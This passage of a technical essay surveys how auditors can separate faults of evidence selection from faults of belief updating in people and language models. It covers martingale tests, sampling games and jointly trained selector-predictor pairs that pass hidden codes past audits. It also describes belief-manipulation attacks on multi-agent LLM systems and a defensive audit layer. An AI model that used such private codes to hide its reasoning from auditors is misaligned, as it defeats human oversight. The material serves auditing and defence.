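Depending on the design and the penalties, between 38% and 62% of the entries in models with 125 million parameters varied with context and were usually close to 0 or 1. Some had recognisable meanings, such as people or economic topics, but only about half of a sample were easy to name. Most versions performed about as well as an ordinary transformer, but the one that bounded every value without further changes was noticeably worse at predicting the last words of passages. Each result comes from a single training run.

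Readable values would let an auditor check what a head detects at each token without first working out where the head attends. The auditor would still need the attention weights to know how much each detection contributes to the head's output. For example, a weighted average of 0.5 for "people" could come from two equally weighted tokens, one that clearly refers to people and one that clearly doesn't, or from a single ambiguous token with all the weight.

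## Measuring selection and updating separately from behaviour

An auditor who can't interpret a model's internals can still study its queries, reports and actions. Economists and psychologists have long studied people this way, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models. The main difficulty is that a fault in selecting evidence and a fault in updating on it can produce identical behaviour.

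### Two agents who are 65% sure

Two agents each have to say which of two equally likely illnesses a patient has, and how confident they are. One is timid: it sees a signal that points to the right illness 80% of the time, but reports only 65% confidence. The other is poorly informed: it sees a signal that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence, as Bayes' theorem requires. Their confidence reports are the same, but checking their answers against the true diagnoses shows that the timid agent is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the poorly informed one in 65.

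Knowing the truth doesn't let an auditor distinguish every pair of agents. Suppose a careless agent has access to the 80% signal but takes it in only half the time, and otherwise guesses. It is right in 65% of cases, so if it always reports 65% confidence, it matches the poorly informed agent in both confidence and accuracy. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know what evidence each could have used. The timid agent's behaviour also has two possible explanations. It may respond too weakly to a signal it knows to be 80% reliable, or it may apply Bayes' theorem perfectly while believing that the signal is 65% reliable.

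Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive, which is a further problem for an auditor who sees only actions. For example, a doctor who withholds treatment may think the illness is unlikely or may fear the side effects. So the auditor needs to know the truth in each case, what evidence was available, how reliable it was, and which questions the agent asked. If the auditor has to infer beliefs from actions, they also need to know how much the agent values each outcome.

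### Three tests

| Test | What the auditor does | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied evidence | gives the agent evidence and compares its belief with the Bayesian posterior | the evidence |
| Ideal updater | passes the agent's queries, with the answers, to a perfect Bayesian and scores what they reveal | the updater |
| Expected belief | checks whether the agent's future belief equals its present belief on average | neither |

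The supplied-evidence test is easiest to score in *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. An 80% signal should move the timid agent by ln 4, or 1.39, but the agent moves by 0.62, which is 45% of the correct distance. The auditor chose the evidence, so the agent's questions can't affect this score, but how the agent selects from the evidence after seeing it still can.

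The ideal-updater test removes the agent's own reading of the answers from the score, but that reading still affects what the agent chooses next. A doctor who misreads one result may order the wrong follow-up, and this will lower her selection score.

The expected-belief test needs neither the truth nor the reliability of the evidence. If $b_t$ is an agent's probability for some claim at time $t$, the requirement is

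$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1}\mid b_t\,]=b_t.$$

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. For example, the doctor's probability of illness before the original test is 0.30. It has a 38% chance of rising to 0.63 and a 62% chance of falling to 0.10, and the average weighted by those chances is 0.30. The prisoner who could foresee his drop to 1/2 violated this requirement.

The timid agent passes this test after one signal, because its belief moves from 50% to 65% or 35% equally often. It fails after a second signal of the same kind. Suppose the first signal moved its belief to 65%. A second signal that agrees moves it to about 78%, and one that disagrees returns it to 50%. The two signals agree 68% of the time, so its belief averages about 69% after the second signal, when it should average 65%. The poorly informed agent's signals agree only 54.5% of the time, so its average stays at 65%.

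### Three doctors with the same beliefs

Selection alone can also make someone fail the expected-belief test. Suppose the laboratory forwards only positive results, and the doctor assumes that silence means nobody ran the test. Her belief rises to 0.63 after a positive result and otherwise stays at 0.30, for an average of about 0.43, even though she conditionalises correctly on the content of every result she gets. Professor Polder's critics, who noticed aggression first, would fail for much the same reason.

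A stubborn doctor who receives every result but refuses to lower her estimate after a negative one ends up with exactly the same beliefs, but her fault is in updating. A misinformed doctor could also end up with them. She expects about 30% of patients to get a definitive all-clear, which would lower her estimate to 0, but the laboratory never issues one. She applies Bayes' theorem correctly and expects her estimates to average 0.30, yet they again average 0.43. An auditor who sees only the beliefs can tell that something is wrong with all three doctors, but not which doctor has which fault.

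The misinformed doctor is an example of a general result. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves that almost any way of changing beliefs looks like Bayesian updating by someone with a mistaken model of the signals. The proof adds an imaginary signal that never arrives, and chooses the beliefs that would follow it so that later beliefs average to the prior under the agent's mistaken model. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agent gives each of them some probability, every pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' theorem. The agent's actual later beliefs have to average to the prior only if the agent is right about how often each signal occurs. A later version, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), doubts that Bayesian updating can be tested at all in many environments.

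Data on an agent's plans as well as its choices help somewhat. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its choices after a signal match the plans it preferred beforehand. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a standard result that any such agent can be represented as a Bayesian with some subjective view of where its signals come from. An auditor could therefore ask each doctor in advance how she would bet after each result. A stubborn doctor who had planned to lower her estimate would break her plan, while the misinformed doctor would keep to hers.

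An auditor of a language model can also let the model generate the observations. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property over a sequence of the model's own answers. Each answer is drawn from the model's forecast, so the forecast is correct by construction. A wrong forecast therefore can't explain a violation, as it could for the misinformed doctor, but the test doesn't show how the model would treat evidence from outside.

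### How far beliefs should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a comparison between two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in belief, and *uncertainty* is $b(1-b)$. For a Bayesian who is right about the signals, the two balance on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(b_{t+1}-b_t)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[b_0(1-b_0)-b_T(1-b_T)\big].$$

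Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability of two heads, which starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, her belief drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4.

Too much movement points to overreaction or neglect of the prior, and too little points to underreaction or confirmation bias, so the direction of the deviation alone doesn't identify the bias. Augenblick and Rabin show that an auditor can distinguish all four biases, at least in simple settings, by comparing movement and uncertainty reduction separately with those of a Bayesian who saw the same signals. To do this, the auditor needs to know the signals. Selection can also mimic a bias. The doctor whose laboratory hides negative results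 shows too much movement, although she never overreacts to anything she sees.

The comparison misses some faults completely. It detects drift towards or away from 50%, but an agent that always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, even though the change is predictable. An agent that gathered no evidence and never changed its beliefs would also pass, so a good score doesn't show whether the agent asked useful questions.

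The test found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction among more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable trait. That trait might be a habit of overreacting to the news or of reading the more dramatic news.

### Inferring attention from choices

Economists who study *rational inattention* assume that attention takes effort and that people direct it where the benefit justifies that effort. Caplin and Dean (2015) devised a test of whether a pattern of mistakes fits this assumption in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. The test requires data on the true state, the chosen action and the payoffs, but not on what anyone noticed.

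*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment by Dean and Neligh as an example. People saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to their chance of winning a cash prize. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% at 5 points to 71% at 40, 72% at 70 and 75% at 95.

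One condition, *no improving action switches*, tests how people use their information. People meet it if they couldn't have earned more by changing every instance of one answer to another. For a reward of 5 points, people answered "49" correctly in 37% of trials and wrongly in 20%, so they would have earned less by changing every "49" to "51". They also met the condition for "51", which they answered correctly in 30% of trials and wrongly in 13%. If the figures for "49" had been reversed, they would have had useful information and misused it.

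The other condition, *no improving attention cycles*, tests how people allocate attention. People meet it if they couldn't have earned more in total by swapping the attention they paid to different problems. They met it here, because swapping their accuracy rates for the 5-point and 40-point rewards would have gained 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points on the small reward and lost 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 on the large one. They would have failed if they had been more accurate for the smaller reward.

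If attention had a fixed limit but took no effort to use within it, people should have been as accurate for 5 points as for 95. Caplin and colleagues test this with a stricter condition, which people failed in most of the tasks studied. The researchers also report that an algorithm for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays passed Caplin and Dean's two conditions but failed the stricter one.

An agent that passes both conditions makes choices consistent with good updating and sensible attention, but it may lack either or both. For example, the timid agent can accept or decline a bet on an illness. In an even bet, it wins 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong, so it accepts and gains 0.6 on average. In a harsher bet, it loses 2 if wrong. At 65% confidence it expects to lose 0.05, so it always declines, although accepting would have gained 0.4 on average.

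Someone who sees only these choices finds no trace of the signal in the harsher problem, so the agent seems not to have looked, and declining is right for an agent that hasn't looked. Swapping attention between the two problems would also appear to lower its total from 0.6 to 0.4. The agent therefore passes both conditions, and its updating error looks like a reasonable decision about when to pay attention. Asking how confident it is in the harsher problem would reveal the error, because it would say 65% for an illness that is the right one 80% of the time.

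### People and language models in a sampling game

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) built a game around the ideal-updater test. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then says which one is different. Only the final answer counts towards success. The game also blocks up to three buttons in each round, which tests whether players switch to the next most promising one.

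Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400 in every condition. The researchers gave every player's observations to an ideal guesser. They measured loss from sampling as the gap between the score from the best possible play and the ideal guesser's score, and loss from inference as the gap between the ideal guesser's score and the player's own.

| Success rate | Humans | Models with extended reasoning |
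|---|---|---|
| Best possible play | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Player's samples, ideal guess | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Player's samples, player's own guess | 60.5% | 59.8% |

People and models had similar scores for different reasons. People sampled almost perfectly and lost 5.8 percentage points through inference, while the models lost 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before answering, reduced the models' inference loss by 10.9 points on average but their sampling loss by only 3.0. At least one model wrote more reasoning per sampling choice than per final answer, so a lack of reasoning about sampling doesn't explain the difference in that model.

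The two losses are partly linked. The best way to sample in this game is to press whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the odd one out, so a player with a poor memory of earlier results will also sample badly. In simulations, giving the optimal player a memory that overweighted either early or recent results raised both losses. Across players, the fitted memory setting explained 27% of the variation in sampling loss, compared with 8% for the setting that controlled how strongly beliefs guided sampling. Some of what the test counts as poor selection may therefore result from poor updating. Poor selection can also hide poor updating, because a player who sampled uselessly would leave even an ideal guesser without useful evidence and so would show no inference loss.

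### Updating too little and too much

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a version of the supplied-evidence test in games against an opponent with a fixed, hidden strategy. If one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time, each A should raise a player's log odds for the first type by ln 2. The researchers compared correct changes like this one with the changes in a model's beliefs, which they read from its internal activity with a probe.

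Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount early in the game, but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between its actual and correct changes had also fallen to less than half its initial value. The model's own moves couldn't have affected the evidence, because the opponent's strategy ignored them. The whole history was in the prompt, but the opponent's first and latest actions were much easier to recover from the model's internal activity than those in between. The model may therefore have been losing track of part of the history as well as giving new evidence too little weight.

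Akke, Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (2026). Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments from seven existing datasets, for example to find the best combination of ingredients for a reaction. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely the five models thought each option was to be part of the best combination. The models overreacted at every step, whether the prompt named the chemicals, hid their names or disguised the whole task. Their estimated beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

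This study used two expected-belief tests, the comparison of movement with uncertainty reduction and the *Martingale Score*, which He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Martingale Score*. The score is the slope $\beta_1$ in the regression

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{before}}+\text{error}.$$

A Bayesian should score zero. A score of 0.1 means that a belief starting at 0.8 rises, on average, by 0.05 more than one starting at 0.3. A negative score means that beliefs that start high tend to fall relative to those that start low.

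Noise in measuring beliefs can produce a negative score by itself. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.5, but each measurement reads 0.4 or 0.6 at random. A reading of 0.6 is followed on average by a drop of 0.1, and a reading of 0.4 by a rise of 0.1, which gives a slope of −1. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction.

He and colleagues had found positive scores, meaning entrenchment, in models forecasting events, judging contested opinions and predicting which academic papers a conference would accept. This kind of random noise can't explain a positive score, because it lowers the slope. But a model reasoning at length generates many of its own arguments. If it generated mostly arguments for its opening view, it would also become entrenched, even if it updated correctly on each one. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, so the measure does track something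 harmful, whether the cause is selection, updating or both.

Llama's underreaction and the biochemical models' overreaction are compatible. An agent that treated every signal as 65% reliable would show both, moving 45% as far as it should after an 80% signal and about three times as far after a 55% signal. Akke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people and language models overreacted to weak signals, and a few noisy results from a vast range of candidates are weak signals.

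The stage of the task probably also matters. As the record grew, updates in the strategic games went from about the right size to too small, while those in the biochemical task went from much too large to better calibrated. Both patterns could occur if the models' response to new evidence shrinks too quickly. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models, measured beliefs differently and judged them by different standards. Sobotka and colleagues knew how strong each piece of evidence was, whereas Akke and colleagues compared each model's beliefs only with its own earlier ones. Some of the apparent overreaction in the biochemical task could therefore come from a mistaken prior about what the experiments would show.

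### Which belief to measure

An auditor can ask a model what it believes, probe its internal activity, or infer its belief from its actions. Akke and colleagues compared the beliefs expressed in the models' reasoning with beliefs inferred from the experiments they proposed, and found fairly close agreement, with a correlation of 0.76. The inference assumes that models propose what they think is best, but a good experimenter sometimes tests an unpromising option to learn more about it.

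Sobotka and colleagues found much larger gaps. Probed beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons. The models' actions did not reflect either kind of belief very well. In about 95% of the repeated games, choosing the best response to the probed belief would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice.

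The researchers trained the probe to predict the right answer, so it finds the most accurate information that a simple formula can extract, whether or not the model uses that information. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model knows better than it acts. To test whether the model uses the information, the researchers pushed its internal activity towards a particular belief. In the repeated games, the models' choices moved towards those the belief called for in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, the result for one model was little better than chance. The probed belief therefore has some influence on the model's choices, but not enough to be treated as a measure of whatever drives them.

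Such disagreement can change an audit's verdict. Suppose the evidence supports 80% confidence that the opponent will play A, and the model's confidence is 80% according to the probe, 65% according to its stated answer, and 50% according to its actions. On the supplied-evidence test, the probed belief passes, the stated belief shows underreaction, and the action-implied belief suggests that the model ignored the evidence. To predict what the model will do, an auditor should give most weight to its actions. The probe is more useful for finding out what information reached the model.

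Even two kinds of action can imply different beliefs. In the sampling game, the best policy is to choose the most probable button both when sampling and when giving the final answer. After 15 rounds, GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave final answers with an 80% probability of being right, given the evidence it had seen, but the buttons it chose to sample had only a 61% probability. Its final answers suggest that it updates fairly well, so its sampling choices may mean either that it updates less well than those answers suggest or that it makes little use of its beliefs when choosing what to sample.

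## What separate audits of a jointly trained pair can miss

An agent may be unsound even if its selector and updater each pass a separate audit, because parts that train together can develop private conventions. Researchers have studied this most closely in *select-then-predict* systems, which classify texts or images. A selector processes the whole input and picks out a small part, and a predictor then classifies the input from that part alone. Training usually rewards both networks for correct classifications and penalises the selector for picking too much. These systems are attractive because the predictor never receives what the selector leaves out, so people can treat the selected part as the reason for the classification.

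### Verdicts from "the" and "a"

Suppose the task is to decide whether a beer review is positive. Half of the reviews are positive, and every review contains both "the" and "a". The selector reads the review and shows the predictor "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative. The predictor has learned this rule, so it is always right.

The words are real, but neither is evidence about the beer. Someone who learned only that a review contains "the" should stay at 50%. The selector's choice of word, however, is conclusive:

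$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{selector shows “the”}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

Both parts would pass the previous section's tests of single components. The selector passes because an ideal Bayesian who knew its rule could recover every verdict from the selected words, and the predictor passes because its confidence equals the correct posterior given that rule. Yet the selector does all the assessing before it picks a word. If it misreads a sarcastic review, the predictor will repeat the mistake, and a selected word like "the" won't show why. This matters a great deal to someone who treats the selected words as reasons, or the predictor as a second opinion, but hardly at all to someone who only wants accurate verdicts.

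Most real selections are less extreme. Suppose "wonderful" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. Learning that a review contains the word should raise the probability that it is positive from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the selector shows "wonderful" only after correctly judging a review to be positive, seeing the word raises the probability to 1. The additional rise from 0.8 to 1 comes from the selector's choice to show the word.

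In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) say, roughly, that a selection *encodes* the label if the label still depends on what the selector chose once the selected values are known. Encoding in this sense is a failure of ignorable selection. They also found it in explanations that a language model generated.

### How training produces a code

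*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), an early description of the problem, used a similar example, in which the selector shows the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that such codes can be the best strategy under the usual training objective. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the optimal selector picks at most one feature, because picking more would add to the penalty without improving the verdict.

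An image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels has enough positions that the choice of a single pixel can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits of information, while identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. L2X, an existing select-then-predict system, classified 96.0% of the digits correctly when its predictor received one pixel per image. A network given whole images classified 97.8% correctly.

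Even when the selected part is genuine evidence, the selection can leave out the fact that mattered most. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, helps determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray will be more useful. A selector could read the troponin result and show the predictor only the more useful image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, but a person reading the selection would not learn that troponin played a part. In simulated data with this structure, three jointly trained systems selected the deciding feature only 24% to 62% of the time.

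A code can also start by accident. Suppose a new selector happens to show a full stop for 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. The predictor learns that a full stop means a 60% chance of a positive review. The selector then earns more reward by showing full stops for positive reviews, which makes them an even better signal. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that this can happen even if the original data contain no misleading correlations.

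Liu and colleagues looked for meaningless patterns that a predictor might rely on by training a selector to pick about 10% of each review without rewarding it for accuracy. A predictor trained on these nearly random snippets reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while another predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same snippets. They conclude that the first predictor was relying on meaningless patterns. That seems right, but the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have been memorising snippets rather than learning a code that would work on other reviews. The 58% may also understate how much real evidence the snippets contained, because the second predictor was not trained on snippets.

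Pressure to select little can cause trouble even when the pair has developed no code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) analyses networks that select part of a graph, such as some of the atoms and bonds in a molecule. It proves that, with a perfect classifier, the training objective is lowest exactly when the selector returns the smallest part that preserves the classifier's answer. Suppose the question is whether a molecule contains fluorine. If it doesn't, any single atom preserves the answer "no", but a carbon atom doesn't explain that answer.

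### Evidence the updater hasn't practised on

The predictor that scored 58% points to a second way separate audits can mislead. Suppose an updater always misreads one rare kind of evidence and handles everything else correctly. If that kind makes up 1% of the test set, the updater scores 99%. If its own selector favors unusual cases and sends that kind 30% of the time, the updater's accuracy falls to 70%. Favoring unusual cases may be a sound way to select evidence, and the updater's test was accurate for the evidence it used.

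This makes selections difficult to evaluate. Jethani and colleagues point out that a model trained on complete images may respond unpredictably when most of the pixels are missing. Training a new model on the selector's output would prepare it for such images, but it could also learn the selector's code. They instead train an evaluator on random subsets, showing each feature with probability one half regardless of the image. The choice of features then carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from their values.

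### Testing with a substitute partner

The evaluator can then replace the predictor. Jethani and colleagues tried this with four systems that classify digits. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X train the selector and predictor together. REAL-X trains its predictor on random subsets, so the predictor never learns from the selector's choices.

| System | Accuracy with own predictor | Accuracy with substitute |
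|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. REAL-X did much better, and two radiologists who compared the four systems on 50 chest X-rays also ranked its selections best on average. REAL-X still lost 7 points on the digits, possibly because its selector had found pixels that exploited its own predictor's errors. A selector can learn to do this even when the predictor is prevented from learning patterns in the selector's choices.

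The substitute also has a gap in its training, because its training images had about half of their pixels showing and almost certainly never just one. Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but that comparison is feasible only when there are few features. The gap hardly affects the verdict on L2X, since a single pixel's value could never identify 96% of digits, but it might affect INVASE's 50.3%.

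A component that fails with a substitute partner may still be using a good convention. A sensor that reports only large readings and the first controller in Witsenhausen's problem both use useful codes, but would do badly with a partner that didn't know them. The auditor has to decide whether the convention suits the system's purpose. For example, a private code doesn't suit a select-then-predict system that is supposed to show people its reasons.

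Liu and colleagues instead replaced the selector with an attacker that picks words from a review to get the wrong verdict. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can show it a full stop from a negative one. This is much harder if the predictor relies on praise and the review contains none. The attacks usually succeeded against an ordinary system, but only about half the time after the researchers trained the predictor to give each verdict a 50% probability whenever it saw the attacker's selections.

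On reviews of hotel service, this training raised the overlap between the selected words and the words people had marked as reasons from 33.5 to 47.1 on a 100-point scale. Accuracy was 97.5% before and 97.0% after, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement. Each text result comes from a single run. The training may also make the predictor too cautious, because the attacker can sometimes find real praise in a negative review, which teaches the predictor to answer 50% when it sees such praise. If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor will still be at least 75% confident that a review with praise is positive, but the correct figure could be higher.

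### Choosing before reading

An auditor could instead require the selector to choose which word positions to show before it reads a review. Its choice then can't depend on the verdict, but it also can't pick out the most informative words. In one experiment in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a predictor that saw a random 10% of the words was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 82.1% when a selector had read the review first and 87.6% with the full text.

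Fixing only the rule in advance is less demanding but achieves less. The selector's designers could publish the rule "Show 'the' if the review is positive" years before anyone wrote the review. An updater that knew the rule could compute the correct posterior, but the word itself would still be no reason to think the beer was good.

One compromise is to let the selector read the text without seeing the verdict. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead gave the selector a verdict, predicted by another network from the full text, and let it select about eight words from short reviews of a beer's appearance. The predictor was then right 87.0% of the time, almost as often as with the whole review. But a separate network could predict the verdict from the words the selector had left out 85.8% of the time, compared with 74.6% when the selector didn't receive a verdict. Receiving the verdict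 apparently led the selector to leave out the real evidence.

Withholding the verdict is not enough, because a selector that can read a review well can infer it. To address this, the paper adds a third network trained to predict the verdict from the unselected words, and the selector is trained to make that prediction fail. This lowered accuracy on the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the main predictor's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. A network given no words gets about 51%, so a good deal of evidence still remained outside the selection.

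An agent that asks one question at a time has less opportunity to use its choice of evidence as a code. If each question depends only on a record that the updater can also see, the choice of question can't give the updater any information that isn't already in that record. The selector can still pass on hidden information when it reads more than it shares, for example when one model reads twenty documents and quotes three of them to another.

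### Auditing the pair as a whole

Testing the selector and updater together deals with much of the practice problem, because the updater receives evidence from its own selector. The result holds only for situations like those tested, since the selector may select different evidence elsewhere. An accuracy test also misses codes, since the pair that uses "the" and "a" as a code would get a perfect score. An audit of the pair therefore has to examine how it reaches its verdicts as well as how often they are right.

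*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about systems built from several language-model agents. An attacker can manipulate such a system's beliefs even if its model, search tool and memory each look harmless when tested alone. Li, Wang and colleagues want auditors to be able to trace evidence from its source to the belief it changes, which requires the system to record both.

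### Recording beliefs and the evidence for them

In their proposed design, each recorded belief has a strength, an uncertainty, links to its evidence, a rating of the source's reliability, and a score for how vulnerable it is to manipulation. A language model proposes a change. The system then traces the evidence to its origins, so that five messages repeating one document count as a single source. Finally, it limits how far the belief's strength can move:

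$$B = \eta\,Q\,(1-u)\,(1-r).$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the verified evidence, $u$ is the uncertainty about the claim, $r$ measures how much the message relies on pressure such as urgency or emotional framing, and $\eta$ sets the scale. If $\eta = 1$, $Q = 0.5$, $u = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, the limit is 0.2, so the system would cut a proposed increase of 0.6 to 0.2.

This limit conflicts with Bayesian updating. In the earlier thermometer example, the less certain person changed their estimate more, but here greater uncertainty makes the permitted change smaller. If $u$ were 0.9 in the example, the limit would be 0.025. The check would therefore slow learning most when the agent has the most to learn, and it would also hold back true warnings that are urgent.

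Li and colleagues built and tested a prototype. They gave a model 1,013 deceptive requests involving images, and 68% of its responses were unsafe. The prototype let through unsafe responses in 8.2% of cases and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless ones. A simpler version, in which a language model judged each update, let through 3.7% but blocked 25% of the harmless cases. In another test, the prototype stopped every attempt to make an agent use a malicious tool, but so did a plain list of trusted tools.

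The third test suits the design best because its attacks built up over four rounds, for instance by repeating claims from a common source. An agent without protection accepted unsafe updates in 74 of 240 cases, and a list of verified sources reduced this to 24. The full prototype accepted none and blocked no harmless updates. Without its checks for shared sources and accumulated changes, it again accepted 74. The researchers removed both checks at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The attacks were also the kinds these checks were designed to catch. Two other simulations in the paper only illustrate the idea, because they assume how beliefs respond to the attacks. The part of the design that models how consensus spreads through groups of agents is still only a proposal.

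This kind of check should catch the crudest codes, such as selecting the word "the", which doesn't support any claim about beer. It is much less likely to catch a selector that quotes only the praise from a mixed review, because every quotation would be real and relevant, and the record wouldn't contain the omitted criticism.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiCompass, a system that reduces this risk by using one record of all its experiments both to revise beliefs and to guide exploration. Each hypothesis is a program, so the system can run it against every past experiment and label each result as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral. A language model reads the labels and divides its confidence among the hypotheses. Conflicts that no hypothesis explains suggest what to investigate next. Because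 both uses depend on the same record, a conflict wrongly labeled as neutral may cause the system both to keep believing a false hypothesis and to miss a reason to look for a better one.

The researchers tested EpiCompass with three models on simulated physics and chemistry problems. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, it found the correct altered law of physics in 60.9% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for a simple agent and 53.7% for the best alternative. With EpiCompass, the share of attempts in which the agent noticed conflicting evidence but failed to revise its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, while the share in which it explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. An explicit record therefore seems to have helped more with updating beliefs than with choosing evidence.

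In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use different components to choose evidence and to update on it. A language model decides what to do in a text-based game, while a separate program tracks where an object might be. The model can query the program for a list of the object's possible locations and their probabilities. The program conditionalises on whatever the model finds.

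Combining these beliefs with a tool for checking whether actions were possible helped every agent that Kumar and colleagues tested, across three games. In two of the games, they also tried a program that remembered what the agent had seen but assigned no probabilities to what it hadn't, and this helped less than the full beliefs. However, they wrote the beliefs and the updating rules by hand, using their knowledge of how each game works. Their tests show that accurate beliefs are useful to an agent, but not how a system could learn such beliefs itself.

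### Whether the recorded belief drives the action

An agent's recorded beliefs, like its stated ones, may not be the beliefs it acts on. In one of Kumar and colleagues' games, the agent had to find an egg, which was in the rubbish bin. The program gave every possible place the same initial probability, but the agent checked the fridge, a countertop and the microwave before the bin. It was evidently also using its own expectations about where people keep eggs. An auditor who examined only the program's beliefs would have found them correct but couldn't have predicted the order of the search.

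EpiCompass leaves a similar gap. The language model assigns the recorded confidence levels and later receives them in a summary, but it also has the full history of the investigation and can act on its own reading of that history. Removing the belief updates cut accuracy on the chemistry problems from 79.0% to 67.9%, so the update step evidently matters. But the test removed a whole step of reasoning, so the drop doesn't show that the agent followed the particular confidence levels it recorded.

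Sobotka and colleagues intervened on probed beliefs, a method that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks above merely reading a quantity from a network's activity. The same kind of intervention works on a written record. An auditor can change one recorded belief, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent acts differently. Kumar and colleagues did something close to this in a version of a game where some hiding places were much likelier than others. When they removed the probabilities and shuffled the list of places, the agent had similar success but took longer to find things, so the recorded probabilities somewhat influenced where it looked. Li and colleagues' four-round test provides no comparable evidence because it counted which updates the system accepted and didn't measure what the agent did afterwards.

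A designer could let the acting component see only the record. Every action would then have to depend on what the record contains, but not necessarily on the beliefs it appears to state. If the component that writes the record trains with the one that acts on it, they could develop a code in the record's wording or the order of its entries, much as the other pair did with "the" and "a". Kumar and colleagues' agent can't learn such a code, because its parameters are frozen and it never trains with the program that keeps the beliefs.
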